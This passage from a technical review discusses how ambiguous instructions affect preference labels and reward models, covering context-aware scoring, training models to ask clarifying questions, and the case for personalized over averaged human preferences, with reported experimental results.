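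Loss of data is the most likely cause. A simple reward filter also did worse than the full dataset, at 9.00%. Even with the rewritten instructions, filtering gave 10.09%, compared with 18.78% for keeping them all. A model that has only learned to imitate answers may need more preference data than a finished chat model. In the Alignment Data Map experiments, Llama-3-8B also did worse with a random third of UltraFeedback than with all of it.

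A comparison with a random subset of the same size as RIP's would have tested this explanation. Without it, the 8.63% shows that RIP transferred poorly to this set-up, but is only weak evidence that repairing instructions generally beats removing them.

### Adding the missing context before scoring

Rewriting "Tell me about Mercury" as a question about the planet makes the label meaningful but removes the original request from training. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) suggest adding the missing information during scoring. The scorer first receives or infers a context, such as "the user is studying astronomy", and then compares the responses in that context.

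They show that the scorer's error has two possible sources. Let Δ be the true gap between two responses, averaged over the contexts that users might have in mind, and Δ_z the gap in context z. Hats mark the scorer's estimates. Then

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z|+\sum_z|\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)|$$

The first sum is the error in comparing the responses when the context is known. The second is the error from misjudging how common each context is. In the earlier Mercury example, each essay is 4 points better for the users who want its topic, and users are evenly split, so the true gap is 0. A scorer that assigns a 75% probability to users wanting the planet rates the planet essay 2 points higher. If its comparisons within both contexts are exact, the first sum is 0 and the second is 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, which accounts for the whole error.

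Supplying the context removes the second error, provided that the scorer pays attention to it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo build pairs in which the better response depends entirely on the context. For an essay about pineapple on pizza, one response wins if the user wants nutrition and history, and the other wins if the user wants economics. Without context, every scorer was right about half of the time, as intended. With context, accuracy was:

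| Scorer | Short criterion | Description of the user's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, retrained on such pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 examples) | 97% | 95% |

The retrained model had an advantage on the test because its training data was made in the same way. On a dataset from other researchers, it was still more accurate than the original reward model, at 78.7% compared with 67.9%.

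Scorers can also ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues told scorers that the user wanted deliberately bad responses. A scorer that followed this context should have reversed nearly all of its usual preferences. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the original Mistral model still favoured the normally better response 64.8% of the time, and the retrained model did so 51.8%.

Finding the right context is the harder problem. On ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs, the retrained model agreed with people's choices 77.2% of the time without context and only 78.1% of the time with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and responses. Agreement reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, but a context written this way can reveal that choice.

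Past choices can help when the same user returns. Pitis and colleagues invented five users, had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs as each of them would, and inferred a profile from a few of those labels. Their retrained scorer agreed with 52.8% of the remaining labels when given no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two labels, and 76.2% with one inferred from 32. With the true profile, it agreed with 80.3%. They tested how well the scorer predicts preferences but did not train a chat model on its labels.

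Whether the model writing the responses receives the context also matters. In the comparisons by Malaviya and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost to Llama 3.1 405B when only the LLM judges had the context. When both models also received it before answering, Claude won 75.3% of the time. Giving context only to the judges can correct a label, but both responses may still be generic.

Later researchers have tried to generate the missing criteria automatically. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a language model write criteria for each prompt and keeps them only if a judge using them reproduces the human labels. This works when the label is right, but with the two Mercury essays it would keep whichever criteria happened to justify an arbitrary choice. *C2* (2026) adds a safeguard by having the scorer first decide whether the criteria are helpful or misleading.

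Good criteria seem to matter more for instruction-following than for chat. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared generated criteria with experts' criteria. On instruction-following tasks, the scorer was right on 37.0% of pairs when its criteria covered none of the experts' and on 72.0% when they covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many they covered. This may be because even the experts' criteria leave out what people want from an open-ended conversation.

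### Training a model to ask

A model could also ask the user what the request means, but a scorer that reads only one response tends to undervalue a question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) therefore labels a question by what happens after the user replies.

They used factual questions for which several annotators had given different answers. Each answer stands for one simulated user. If the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies according to the answer they expect, and the model answers each user separately. The score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. For "Tell me about Mercury", an essay on the planet might satisfy half of the users, while asking "The planet or the metal?" could satisfy all of them.

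A direct answer wins if it ties with a clarifying question, but asking carries no other penalty. If 95% of users wanted the planet, a question that satisfied everyone would still score higher than an essay about the planet, even though it would delay 19 users for every one it helped.

The experiment isolates the effect of the labels unusually well. Two versions of DPO used the same candidate questions and differed only in whether a standard reward model or the simulated conversations ranked them. The table shows F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the model's answers match those that the different users expected:

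| Model | Answers directly | Imitates example questions | DPO, reward-model labels | DPO, labels from conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The new labels added 4.4 to 5.6 points, but some of the benefit of asking may come from hints. The simulated user knows the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies can still narrow the possibilities. This would help explain why asking also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9.

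All of these models ask a question every time, except the one that answers directly. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models to choose between asking and answering, and these gained less. The Llama 2 version asked in 56% of cases. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from asking at random at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when the question was clear and it knew the answer. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a request that is ambiguous from one user may be clear from another, which is part of the difficulty.

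Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models caught a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so these detection rates overstate how well they can tell the difference. When the models were just given the questions, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie blame this on training that rewards direct answers.

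The newest results are much stronger, though they come from artificial requests. Zhang, Bao and colleagues reported in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (November 2026) that over half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. Seven models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases.

To train a model to ask, they removed information from complete queries, so they knew exactly what was missing. At each point in a conversation, another language model proposed several questions, and a simulated user revealed a missing detail only if a question asked for it. Each question earned credit for the details it uncovered and for how well the conversation went afterward. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B obtained missing information on over 88% of vague queries, without asking too much when the query was complete.

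This procedure is nearly the reverse of Lee and colleagues' rewriting. A developer who has rewritten a vague instruction could keep both versions and treat the details added in the rewrite as what the model should ask for. However, the rewriter's guesses would then define what the user wanted. Simulated users also always reply, whereas real users may not know the missing details or may lose patience.

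Fixed preference pairs may also be a poor way to teach this skill. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) argues that a model must learn both when to ask and which question will recover the missing fact. It also argues that training on fixed choices between asking and answering cannot adapt as the model's conversations change.

### Should ambiguous instructions stay in the data?

A practical reason to keep some ambiguous instructions is that users will go on sending unclear requests, and a model trained only on clear ones will first encounter unclear ones after release. But keeping them is useful only if the labels reward a sensible response. If an essay about Mercury the planet always beats one about mercury the metal, the model learns to guess with more confidence.

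A second argument is that disagreement about the better response can reflect real differences between people. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging preferences suits an imaginary typical user. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, training on the average favours directness and serves the minority badly.

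Averaging preferences can even rank the more harmful response higher. Pitis and colleagues cite a proof that Bradley-Terry training on people with different hidden preferences ranks responses by how often they win (the Borda rule). Suppose response A is 3 points better than B for 60% of readers and 6 points worse for the other 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins about 57% of the labels, so it ranks higher. But A is worse than B by an average of 0.6 points (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6).

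Gârbacea proposes learning individual preferences within shared safety limits, because a system that adapts to each user could manipulate people or reinforce their existing views. Some disagreement is also error. If one annotator misses a false claim in a response, a model should not learn that mistake as a personal preference.

The usual data format cannot express any of this because it has one label per pair, so a preference that divides readers evenly looks the same as one that everyone shares. If different people labelled many similar requests, their conflicting labels could reveal the split. A single automated scorer that always uses the planet interpretation would produce no such conflict.

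Collecting several labels for each pair would record the disagreement, but if the two Mercury essays are the only candidates, the model could at best learn to treat them as equal. It can learn a better way to handle the request only if the candidates include a clarifying question or an answer that covers both meanings. Zhang, Knox and Choi include clarifying questions and keep each annotator's expected answer separate instead of taking a majority vote, so a question that helps everyone can rank above an essay that satisfies only the larger group.
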